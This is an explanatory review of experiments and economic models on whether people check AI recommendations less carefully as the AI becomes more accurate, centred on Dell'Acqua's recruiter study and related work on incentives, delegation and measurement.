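# Does human effort fall as AI assistance becomes more accurate? The experimental evidence

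## What the claim says and how experiments can test it

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Employers use this to screen job applicants, and hospitals use it to read scans. Part of the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, which takes effort. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science have asked whether people make less effort to catch mistakes when the AI is more accurate, and whether their decisions get worse as a result.

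Suppose a recruiter must decide whether to interview an applicant for a job that needs mathematics. Her screen shows the applicant's name, buttons that open parts of the résumé, and an AI's recommendation to interview. She can accept the recommendation at once, or spend half a minute reading the education and work history sections and judging whether they fit the job. Checking looks worthwhile if she knows that the AI is right three times in four, but if it is right 99 times in 100, the half-minute will nearly always be wasted. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which has become the best-known experiment on the subject, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua put 181 professional recruiters in roughly this position.

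In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) used the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" to describe people who cut their effort because their AI assistant predicts well. Dell'Acqua used the phrase in his title two years later, and popular accounts now tend to credit him with it.

### Two claims

People who say that human effort falls as AI assistance becomes more accurate are usually making two claims. The effort claim is that people put less work into each case as the AI becomes more accurate. The joint-accuracy claim is that this drop in effort lowers accuracy by more than the better advice raises it, so the person and the AI together get fewer cases right than the same person would with a less accurate AI.

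The effort claim can be true while the joint-accuracy claim is false. A recruiter who stops checking an AI that is right 95% of the time will miss errors she used to catch, but in most cases she will also be following better advice than before. Whether she makes more or fewer correct decisions depends on which effect is larger, so measuring her effort alone cannot settle the question. Lower effort is also not a fault in itself, since some of the checking she gives up would never have changed a decision.

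People can put in less effort and still perform better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid American adults to judge whether factual statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. People worked less when the estimate was close to certain. They still got more statements right with precise estimates than they would have with vague ones, because the drop in effort was too small to cancel the value of the information. Retellings of the recruiter experiment rarely allow for this possibility. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, for instance, presents it as one finding that recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time and therefore performed better.

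### One hundred invented cases

Suppose that a recruiter decides on 100 résumés, each with an AI recommendation either to interview or to reject. The numbers below are invented.

| | AI's recommendation is correct | AI's recommendation is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter follows it | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Recruiter overrides it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

AI accuracy is the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation is correct, here 80%. Joint accuracy is the share of cases the recruiter decides correctly after seeing the recommendation. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, so she decided correctly in the 76 cases where she followed a correct recommendation and the 8 where she overrode a wrong one, which makes joint accuracy 84%. The follow rate is the share of cases in which her decision matches the recommendation,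 here 88%. Her catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations she overrides, 8 out of 20, or 40%. Her false override rate is the share of its correct recommendations she overrides, 4 out of 80, or 5%.

Write A for AI accuracy, c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate. Then:

joint accuracy = A × (1 − f) + (1 − A) × c

Suppose the recruiter now gets an AI that is right in 90 cases out of 100, and she almost stops checking its recommendations. She overrides none of the correct ones and catches one of the ten errors. Joint accuracy rises from 84% to 91%, even though her effort has fallen sharply. For the joint-accuracy claim to hold, she would have had to judge the weaker AI's recommendations much more accurately. If she had caught 15 of its 20 errors and wrongly overridden only 2 of its 80 correct recommendations, joint accuracy would have been 93%, and switching to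 the better AI would have lowered it by two points.

A person who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI. If joint accuracy is lower than the AI's, the person must be changing correct answers to wrong ones more often than they correct the AI's mistakes, so they are not simply accepting every recommendation.

Researchers often use the follow rate, but it is a poor guide to effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found eight that reported it, under the name "agreement fraction". They object that agreement may only reflect overlap between the person's judgement and the AI's. A recruiter who reads every résumé closely will still agree with a good AI most of the time, because both are right. The rate also rises as the AI improves, even if the person's behaviour doesn't change. If the recruiter's catch rate stays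 at 40% and her false override rate at 5%, an increase in AI accuracy from 80% to 90% raises her follow rate from 88% to 91.5%.

The catch rate comes closer to what matters, but it needs the false override rate beside it. A recruiter could catch every error by overriding everything, and a test that counts only catches would reward her for it, a problem that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) addresses with signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of how well people tell a signal from noise. The usual score is:

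d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 5% becomes about −1.64). A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. In the table, d′ is about 1.39. Suppose the recruiter gets a more accurate AI, and her catch rate halves to 20% while her false override rate drops to about 1.3%. Her d′ is unchanged, so she may be examining the résumés as well as before but wanting stronger evidence before she contradicts an AI that is rarely wrong. The catch rate alone would suggest that she was making less effort.

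Some of the 12 errors that she let through are not signs of neglect either, because they would have fooled anyone who had only the résumé. Over-reliance here means accepting a wrong recommendation that she could have found to be wrong by spending time or effort on checking. Many researchers use the word more loosely, for any acceptance of wrong advice. Other terms also vary between papers. A "hit" in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* is an error that the person corrects, but in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it is a correct recommendation that the person accepts after first disagreeing with it.

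### Three comparisons

To test the effort claim, an experimenter has to vary the AI's accuracy and hold everything else constant. Popular accounts conflate three kinds of comparison, only two of which do this.

An experimenter can compare a better AI with a worse one. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned some recruiters an AI that was right in about 85% of cases and others one that was right in about 75%, and told them how accurate theirs was. A difference in effort between these groups points to accuracy if nothing else differed, but something else often does. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, noticed that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", so the recruiters may have responded to the praise rather than the percentages.

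An experimenter can also compare how much effort people make when the same AI is confident and when it is uncertain. The estimates in the fact-checking experiment were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements with an estimate of 90% were true. The AI's confidence therefore matched its accuracy, and each participant saw the whole range within about an hour. Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. A weakness of this design is that the AI may be confident about easier statements, which people might have hurried through anyway. Results from a condition in which the researchers hid the estimates suggest that these statements were only slightly easier for people, but this is based on how often people were right, not on how fast they worked.

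Comparing AI with no AI tests whether AI advice reduces human effort, an effect called effort crowd-out. When Agarwal and colleagues showed the AI's estimates instead of hiding them, average time per statement fell from about 48 seconds to about 45, and accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. This is effort crowd-out, but the comparison alone cannot show that a more accurate AI would have reduced effort further. Even a mediocre AI could change the job in ways that affect effort: it gives the worker one more thing to read, puts an answer on the screen, and may lead her to conclude that the employer expects less of her.

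Poor joint accuracy is also weak evidence that people are making less effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often test whether people with AI outperform people without it. When they don't, reduced effort is only one possible explanation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions brought radiologists no gain on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight. This under-response is nearly the opposite of letting AI replace their own effort.

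*Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract from Mollick's 2024 book, which brought the idea to a wide audience, mixes up the comparison between AI and no AI with the comparison between stronger and weaker AI. Mollick describes management consultants who worked with or without the language model GPT-4. On a task that the designers chose because the AI would get it wrong, 84% of those without AI found the right answer, against 60 to 70% of those with it. Mollick uses the recruiter experiment to explain this result, saying that a powerful AI had made the consultants less attentive. But no consultant in his account worked with a weaker AI, so the result cannot show that the AI's power caused the problem. He also writes that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none, but Dell'Acqua's averages point the other way.

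The order of events also affects what an experiment can test. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. This design works well for finding out who changes their mind, but poorly for finding out whether advice displaces effort, because people have already done much of the work by the time the advice appears.

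### Measuring effort

Effort here means the work a person puts into a case. Experimenters can't observe all of it, so they record time, clicks or searches, or ask participants how much effort they put in.

Time is easy to log but hard to interpret, because it includes distraction and people tend to speed up with practice whatever the AI does. Some of the time may also go to evaluating the AI's advice rather than the case itself. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application when they had no AI, and about 10 seconds more when they had the weaker AI. Yet the number of times they clicked to open parts of the résumé barely changed from its average of eight. They may have read the same sections more carefully, or they may have been deciding whether to believe the recommendation, and the log would look the same either way. Something similar may happen in office work generally.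 *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers described a shift from gathering information to verifying what the AI had produced, and from solving problems to fitting its answers into their work. Workers may therefore put in the same hours but spend far fewer of them on the problem itself.

Clicks show that someone asked for information about the case, but not that she read it. A recruiter who opens every section out of habit will produce the same count however careful she is that day. When there are only a few buttons to press, the count also cannot rise much.

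Searches are better evidence of checking, since a person who looks something up has gone beyond the information in front of her, but they are hard to record. Agarwal and colleagues put a search link next to each statement in their fact-checking experiment. In the first round, participants clicked it in 36.0% of cases but reported using an outside source in 63.7%. Some presumably searched in another window, where the experimenters could not see it, and some may have claimed checks they never made. Clicks, reported searches and time all fell when the AI's estimates were displayed, so the direction of the effect does not depend on any single measure.

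Self-report is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least trustworthy. People like to appear diligent and have limited insight into their own thinking, as acknowledged in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), which relied on self-report alone. They can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) recounts a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made the programmers 19% slower, but they believed they had been 20% faster.

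## Theory: why a better assistant can lead to less checking

Economists and computer scientists have built several mathematical models of a person deciding how closely to check an AI. The person is usually rational, and weighs the burden of checking against the errors she expects it to prevent. A better AI leaves fewer errors to prevent, so the effort claim is almost built into these models. The models differ on the joint-accuracy claim, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how well checking works and who bears the burden of it.

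### Dell'Acqua's model

Dell'Acqua set out the best-known model in the same paper as the recruiter experiment. Each candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. Bad candidates' scores follow the mirror image, a·(1−s)^(a−1). When a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

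The recruiter sees the score and works out the probability P that the candidate is good. If good and bad candidates are equally common, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives:

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

She can act on this probability alone and be right with probability P or 1−P, whichever is larger. Or she can check, which reveals the truth but reduces her payoff by C, a number between 0 and 1/2. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so checking gives her 1−C for certain. She therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1−C. If C is 0.1, she checks a candidate who has a 70% chance of being good, but accepts one who has a 95% chance without checking.

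A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so fewer candidates fall in the range where she checks. With a useless AI, P is always one half, so she checks everybody and is never wrong. With a perfect AI, she checks nobody and is never wrong either. With any AI in between, she skips the check when a score is extreme enough, and a few of those scores are misleading. As the AI improves, joint accuracy therefore starts at 100%, falls, and climbs back to 100%, which Dell'Acqua calls a U-shape.

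### A worked example

If the odds stay even and the AI counts as recommending an interview whenever its score is above one half, its accuracy is 1 − 0.5^a. Setting a = 2 gives 75% and a = 2.74 gives about 85%, which are the accuracies of the two imperfect AIs in the recruiter experiment.

Let t be the score at which P is exactly C. Rearranging the formula for P gives:

t / (1−t) = (C / (1−C))^(1/(a−1))

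The recruiter rejects candidates who score below t and interviews those who score above 1−t, without checking either group. A good candidate scores below t with probability t^a, and a bad candidate scores above 1−t with the same probability, so her joint error rate is t^a. She checks the remaining candidates, who make up a share (1−t)^a − t^a of the total.

With the 75% AI and C = 0.1, the exponent is 1 and t is 0.1. She checks 0.81 − 0.01 = 80% of cases and gets 1% wrong. With the 85% AI, t rises to about 0.22, so she skips many more candidates. The table gives the results for four AIs and two checking costs.

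| AI accuracy | Cases checked, C = 0.1 | Joint accuracy, C = 0.1 | Cases checked, C = 0.3 | Joint accuracy, C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 98% | 99.8% | 70% | 93.7% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 40% | 91.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 20% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% | 6% | 97.2% |

When checking takes little effort (C = 0.1), replacing the 75% AI with the 85% AI lowers joint accuracy by about 0.6 points. When checking takes more effort (C = 0.3), the same replacement raises joint accuracy by about 1.9 points, even though the recruiter does half as much checking. The effects differ because the U-shaped curve of joint accuracy reaches its lowest point near an 85% AI in the first case and near a 75% AI in the second. A better AI can therefore make joint accuracy worse in the model, but an employer can't use the model to predict whether a particular upgrade will do so without knowing how much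 effort checking takes.

The losses are also small. Throughout the model, a rational recruiter checks whenever the chance of error is above C, so joint accuracy can't fall below 1−C.

### What drives the result

This model assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Reading a résumé may not, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose that a check costs 0.1 but gives the right answer only 90% of the time. The recruiter now checks when P is between 0.2 and 0.8. Moving from the 75% AI to the 85% AI reduces the share of cases she checks from 60% to 32%, but joint accuracy now rises from 90.0% to 92.7% instead of falling. Joint accuracy still dips slightly at lower levels of AI accuracy, from 90% with a useless AI to about 89.5% with one that is right 68% of the time. Dell'Acqua anticipated this, remarking that if effort improved accuracy without making it perfect, the curve would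 look like a J instead of a U.

Joint accuracy also leaves out the effort of checking. If C is subtracted for each case the recruiter checks, her average payoff is higher with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI. It rises from 0.910 to 0.935 at C = 0.1, and from 0.790 to 0.869 at C = 0.3. The better AI leaves only one party worse off, an employer who wants accurate decisions and doesn't pay for the checking, and an employer who pays by the hour does pay for some of it.

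A second theorem in the paper, that people who underrate the AI make better decisions, also assumes perfect checking. At C = 0.1, a recruiter who believes the 85% accurate AI is only 75% accurate will check about three-quarters of cases and reach a joint accuracy of 99.8%. Distrust can only help her, because it leads to more checks and every check succeeds. Distrust can hurt when a person's own judgement is fallible, as with the radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight.

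A less obvious assumption is that the recruiter can see how sure the AI is about each candidate. If she saw only a yes or a no, every recommendation would look equally risky to her, and she would check all of them or none. If C is 0.2, an AI that is 75% accurate is wrong in 25% of cases, so she checks everything and is always right. An AI that is 85% accurate is wrong in 15% of cases, so she checks nothing and her joint accuracy is 85%. Improving the AI by 10 points has lowered joint accuracy by 15 points. If people behave like this, displaying the AI's confidence would prevent much of this loss.

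Athey and colleagues had already derived the effort result from a different setup, in which an employee and an AI both look for worthwhile projects. The AI identifies the employer's best project with probability E. The employee finds projects with probability e, and raising e takes more effort. If the AI has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so the reward for effort shrinks as E grows. In their worked example, e equals 1−E. If the employee's preferred project is worth a share α of the best project's value to the employer, the employer's expected payoff is E + α(1−E)², and the employer would prefer a less reliable AI whenever E < 1 − 1/(2α). With α = 0.8, that means any E below 0.375, and an AI with E below 0.75 is worse than having none. More generally, a weaker AI can be preferable only if the employee's interests are close enough to the employer's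 and effort responds strongly enough to the AI's reliability. In this model, the employee fills in when the AI finds nothing, rather than checking AI answers that might be wrong.

### Checking as a search for errors

Workers can usually choose how thoroughly to check: they can skim a draft, read it properly, or trace every number to its source. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled checking as a search that lasts as long as the worker chooses. In the model, a better AI makes the work faster but leaves its quality unchanged.

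In this model the AI produces a draft that contains an error with probability q. The worker checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance that she has found it by then is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find one. The early minutes achieve the most. An error that she finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that she misses costs someone c minutes later on. She chooses V to minimise the expected total:

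V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c × e^(−V/κ)]

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The saving is q × (c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ). Setting this equal to 1 gives her best checking time:

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If the AI's error rate q is below q†, she doesn't check at all. Above q†, the share of drafts that go out with an error is q × e^(−V/κ). Substituting her optimal V gives q†, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. She keeps checking until the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute, and a worse draft takes longer to reach that point.

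In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error loses ten hours and q† is about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the worker checks each one for about 12 minutes. If it is wrong in 1%, she checks each for about 50 seconds. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error. Her catch rate is about 92% in the first case and 15% in the second, a drop that would look alarming in an experiment, but joint accuracy is the same. Joint accuracy rises only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and she stops checking.

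The algebra comes from B. O. Koopman's work on search for the US Navy in the 1940s, and the constant error rate depends on its assumptions. The rate changes as the AI improves if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve over time, or if the worker stops at the first error she finds instead of reading for a fixed time. Lijo calculated that in the second case, 0.60% of drafts would go out wrong with an AI that errs 30% of the time and 0.84% with one that errs 2% of the time, so the better AI again gives a slightly worse result.

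Losses are larger when the worker is mistaken about the AI. Suppose that the AI's error rate is halved from 20% to 10%, but she believes it is now 1%. She checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong, ten times as many as before the improvement. Lijo shows that the loss from trusting an AI too much by a factor of m is κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided that the worker still does some checking. With m = 10, the loss is 33.5 minutes, even though she finishes about 12 minutes sooner. The loss from trusting it too little by the same factor is only 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the search formula, but for any detection curve, a worker who overrates the AI checks no more than she should and lets through at least as many errors as she would if she judged it correctly.

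Working out when to stop checking takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Lijo tested parts of the model with AI reviewers instead of people, so the experiment can't show how people behave. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked short financial briefs drafted by another Claude model, and could look up as many as nine figures in the companies' filings. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it did more lookups on average as that rate rose. But 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine, and the reviewer switched from none to nine near the error rate at which a full check became worthwhile. This pattern is closer to that of the recruiter who sees only yes or no than to a smooth logarithm. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, 22.5% of briefs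 still contained wrong figures after review, compared with none when the instructions were accurate.

### Paying someone to look for rare errors

So far we have assumed that the worker has her own reasons to care about errors. But an employee may care mainly because her pay depends on catching them, and her employer usually can't see how carefully she checks. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analyzed how this affects the cost of supervision and called the result the human-AI contracting paradox.

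Suppose a reviewer can catch any error with a careful check, which takes effort she values at $1. Her employer pays her a reward for each case that turns out correct. If the AI is right 90% of the time, checking raises her chance of the reward from 90% to 100%, so the reward has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reward has to be at least $100, and at 99.9% it has to be at least $1,000. The employer pays this reward on nearly every case, since nearly every case is correct.

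Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalized Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They proved that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct cases, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q, where q is again the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a high overall score, might slow this growth, but the payment for a risk-neutral reviewer must still rise at least with the logarithm of 1/q. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI will usually have been right on the cases the employer inspects. The proofs assume that pay is never negative, so the employer cannot fine the reviewer for missed errors.

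This gives the employer a reason to want a weaker AI. Suppose each uncaught error costs the employer $5,000. With the 90% AI, it can pay the $10 reward and have no errors. With the 99% AI, it must either pay $100 a case for checking or accept an average loss of $50 a case, both worse than $10. Leaving the AI unchecked becomes the cheapest choice only when the AI is right more than 99.8% of the time. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists preferring less reliable AI as one possible response to the paradox, along with delaying adoption or relying on the AI and accepting occasional failures.

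Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI display a wrong answer in a random share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is $20, checking a case is worth $1 to the reviewer on average, however good the AI is. The employer pays about $1 a case instead of $100. The scheme works only if the reviewer can't recognise planted errors without doing the check and the employer already knows the right answers to those cases. Yin and colleagues tested it by simulation on survey and protein data, with workers whose effort followed the formula, so we don't yet know whether people would respond as predicted. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of incentive schemes on people working with AI as largely unexplored.

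Another option is to make checking easier. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that making inspection faster or easier will improve results. Lijo's model and Dell'Acqua's both support this. In Lijo's, halving the time needed to find an error halves the share of drafts that go out wrong, as long as the worker is still checking. In Dell'Acqua's, lowering C from 0.3 to 0.1 raises joint accuracy with the 75% AI from 91% to 99%, a far larger gain than from any of the AI upgrades in the table.

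An employer may also decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier. This widens the gap in effort between careful and minimal work, so the firm has to pay a larger premium for careful work. Some firms respond by redesigning the job around low effort and low pay, even where careful work would have created more total value. In this account, effort falls because the employer no longer asks for it, an effect that experiments with fixed pay and tasks cannot capture.

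### Choosing whether to do the task at all

A worker with a good AI can also stop doing the task herself. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a worker who first decides whether to delegate the task and then, if she does, how hard to check the result. Her payoff is linear in the probability that she delegates, so except at exact ties she does best by delegating always or never. She ends up doing the work by hand, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. A tiny change in her skill or the AI's accuracy can move her from one to another.

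This example uses Huang and colleagues' illustrative values. A worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand, she succeeds 75% of the time, and her average payoff is 3.5 after subtracting 1 for effort. She can't spot the AI's mistakes, so checking its work is pointless for her. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, relying on it would give her an average of 3.1, so she keeps working by hand. If it succeeds 70% of the time, relying on it gives her 3.8, so she hands everything over. The AI's five-point improvement therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%.

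The worker's choice makes sense for her because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses. Her employer, who gains more from success and loses more from failure, would have preferred that she keep working. If the two had the same interests, access to the AI could never make the employer worse off. Dell'Acqua's result arises for the same reason, since the person who decides how much to check isn't the one who most wants the checking done.

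Whether someone's work gets worse with AI depends on how well they can find its errors. People who check well gain from delegating, but those who check poorly may delegate too much. A modest improvement in checking skill can even do harm if it leads someone to delegate work they still can't check well enough. Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data using one clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI did so in 39.5%, in about a third less time. The example is only meant as an illustration, and data from one clinician could hardly validate the model.

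Similar results can also arise for reasons other than rational laziness. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) describes a decision maker who would rather see the AI proved wrong, because that confirms his own superiority or lets him share the blame. A less accurate AI can then improve the outcome because he relies on it less. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), people choose the level of effort that suits them best, and AI help can lower productivity if the AI is unreliable or if using it affects how their skills develop.

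### Where the models disagree

The models give different answers about what happens to a worker who knows exactly how accurate her AI is.

| Model | Effort as the AI improves | Joint accuracy as the AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua | She checks fewer cases, skipping those where the AI is surest | Falls, then rises |
| Lijo | She spends less time on every case | Stays constant until she stops checking, then rises |
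| Yin and colleagues | She stops checking unless her pay rises steeply | Depends on how she is paid |
| Huang and colleagues | She may switch abruptly from doing the work to accepting the AI's | Can drop at the switch if she is a weak checker |

An experiment with only two levels of AI accuracy can't separate these patterns. If joint accuracy falls as AI accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, the AI might be on the downward side of a U, or a group of weak checkers might have just crossed a threshold. Testing four or five levels would distinguish a smooth dip from a sudden drop or a flat line. Measuring where people spend their effort would also help. Dell'Acqua's recruiter keeps checking the doubtful candidates and stops checking the clear ones, whereas Lijo's worker doesn't know which drafts are risky and spends less time on all of them.

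In Dell'Acqua's model, a person without AI checks everything and is always right, so any imperfect AI should make her less accurate. Evidence contradicts this prediction, at least outside hiring. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues were far from perfect on their own and more accurate with the AI.

Varying pay can also test why people check less. If they check less because checking barely changes their expected reward, a modest bonus for correct answers should increase checking only a little when the AI is very accurate, while the same bonus for catching planted errors should increase it a lot. If they have simply lost interest or attention, both bonuses may fail to increase checking.

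The models also differ on whether telling people the AI's real error rate would help. In Lijo's basic model, a better AI lowers joint accuracy only if people come to trust it more than they should, so telling them the real rate would remove the loss. In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter's accuracy falls even though she knows the AI's precision from the start.

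## The recruiter experiment: design and results

Dell'Acqua tested his model by randomly assigning the 181 recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, which he called "Bad AI" (75% accurate), "Good AI" (85% accurate) and "Perfect prediction" (almost never wrong). He registered his hypotheses and main analyses before contacting any recruiter.

### The recruiters and their task

Dell'Acqua found the recruiters on an online freelance platform. Each had at least a year's experience in human resources, and together they had worked more than 50,000 hours on the platform. About three-quarters were women, and 89% lived in the United States. He advertised the job as screening applicants for a large organisation, on behalf of a consultancy that might have more work later. A recruitment agency helped him make the details convincing, so the recruiters had good reason to treat it as an ordinary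 job.

He hired each of them for one hour at her usual rate, which ranged from $5 to $100 and averaged $40.25. He also paid a bonus of up to $20, which rose with the accuracy of her decisions. An hour was enough time, since recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, or about 15 minutes for all 44, although they also had to read instructions and fill in a questionnaire.

Recruiters saw applicants for a software engineering job one at a time and decided whether to call each one for an interview, with no limit on how many they could choose. The instructions told them to judge only mathematical ability because the client would handle all other criteria separately. The advertisement also warned that they would have little information about each candidate.

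Dell'Acqua built the applications from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), an OECD survey that tests the maths, language and problem-solving skills of working-age adults in 24 countries. Every applicant had therefore taken a maths test, so he could mark each decision as right or wrong. A decision was right if the recruiter chose to interview someone who scored above a set threshold or rejected someone who scored below it. Employers can rarely mark recruiters this way, because they never find out how the people they rejected would have done.

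### The three AIs

The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment on bias in algorithms. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had roughly 400 machine-learning engineers write programs that predict people's maths scores from the facts on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the program counted as graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. For the 85% AI, Dell'Acqua used the best program, the one with the smallest average squared gap between predicted and actual scores. For the 75% AI, he combined two programs from the middle of the ranking. This "Bad" AI was still slightly more accurate than recruiters working alone. The near-perfect AI gave recruiters the answer from the test data instead of a prediction.

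In the earlier experiment, Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers with better training data worked more hours and responded more strongly to incentives. They attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this, and suggest that good data makes each additional hour of programming more productive. In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, good recommendations reduce the recruiter's effort.

Recruiters read a short description of their AI before they started. The descriptions differed in more than the percentage:

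| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it had performed | "well" | "very well" | "extremely well" |
| How the company felt about the candidates selected | "pleased" | "very pleased" | "very pleased" |
| Mistakes on close calls | "some" | "a few" | none mentioned |
| Correct recommendations | "large majority", about 75% | "vast majority", about 85% | "almost always", more than 99% |

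Recruiters with an imperfect AI learned roughly where its errors lay from the reference to close calls. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that they could also see the AI's confidence about a particular candidate, but it is less clear whether they could in the experiment. He writes of recommendations about whether to interview, while his closing questionnaire mentions an "AI-recommended score".

### Practice and scoring

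Recruiters in every group judged the first 4 applications without AI, which gave Dell'Acqua a measure of their initial accuracy. They judged the next 8 with their assigned AI, if they had one. After each of these 12 applications they learned whether their decision had been correct, and none of the 12 affected their bonus. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback.

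Recruiters could try out the AI on the 8 practice cases, but these were too few to show how accurate it was. If errors fall at random, an AI that is 75% accurate makes 2 mistakes in 8 cases on average, and one that is 85% accurate makes 1.2. The 85% AI will still make two or more mistakes about a third of the time, and the 75% AI will make one or none about as often. Recruiters would have learned more about which AI they had from the written description.

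Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters from the main analysis because they failed a simple attention check. In a study of whether people stop paying attention, this exclusion could remove some of the people of most interest. But the failures were spread evenly across the four groups, and he reports consistent results with the 19 included. The exclusions left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. The central comparison, between the 75% AI and the 85% AI, uses half of those decisions, made by 81 recruiters.

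### Measuring accuracy

Dell'Acqua preregistered two measures of accuracy. The first is the share of correct decisions, which is joint accuracy for recruiters who had an AI. The second combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, rated from "not confident at all" to "extremely confident", on a 10-point scale. Correct decisions score from 6 to 10, rising with confidence, and wrong decisions score from 5 down to 1 as confidence rises.

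The score depends heavily on confidence. A recruiter gains one point by changing a hesitant wrong answer to a hesitant right one, but four points by going from hesitant to extremely confident about an answer that was already right. The average score without AI was 7.08, almost exactly what someone would get by being right 72.3% of the time and "very confident" about every answer.

To compare the groups, he fitted a linear regression:

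outcome = β₀ + β₁ × Perfect + β₂ × Good + β₃ × Bad + θ + τ + χ + ε

Perfect, Good and Bad each equal 1 for recruiters with that AI and 0 for everyone else, so β₂, for example, is the average difference between having the 85% AI and having none. The term θ adjusts for how hard each candidate was to judge, τ for whether the application came early or late, and χ for the recruiter's characteristics, such as gender, education and hourly rate. The unexplained remainder is ε. He also allowed for the fact that 32 decisions by one recruiter provide less information than 32 decisions by different people.

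### Main results

The table gives the average for recruiters without AI, then the estimated change with each AI. Follow rates are shown as actual rates rather than changes, because recruiters without AI had nothing to follow. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed between the 75% AI and the 85% AI if both had the same effect.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI | p-value, 75% AI against 85% AI |
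|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | – | 53% | 74% | 85% | not given |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | +3.1 points | +2.1 points | +12.5 points | 0.52 |
| Score on the 10-point scale | 7.08 | +0.29 | +0.08 | +0.76 | 0.06 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | +10.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | below 0.01 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.06 | +0.66 | +0.17 | +0.06 | 0.29 |

When Dell'Acqua also adjusted for recruiters' experience and initial accuracy, the p-values barely changed for correct decisions (0.51) and the 10-point scale (0.05). The gap in time remained significant, and the gap in clicks shrank further (p = 0.49).

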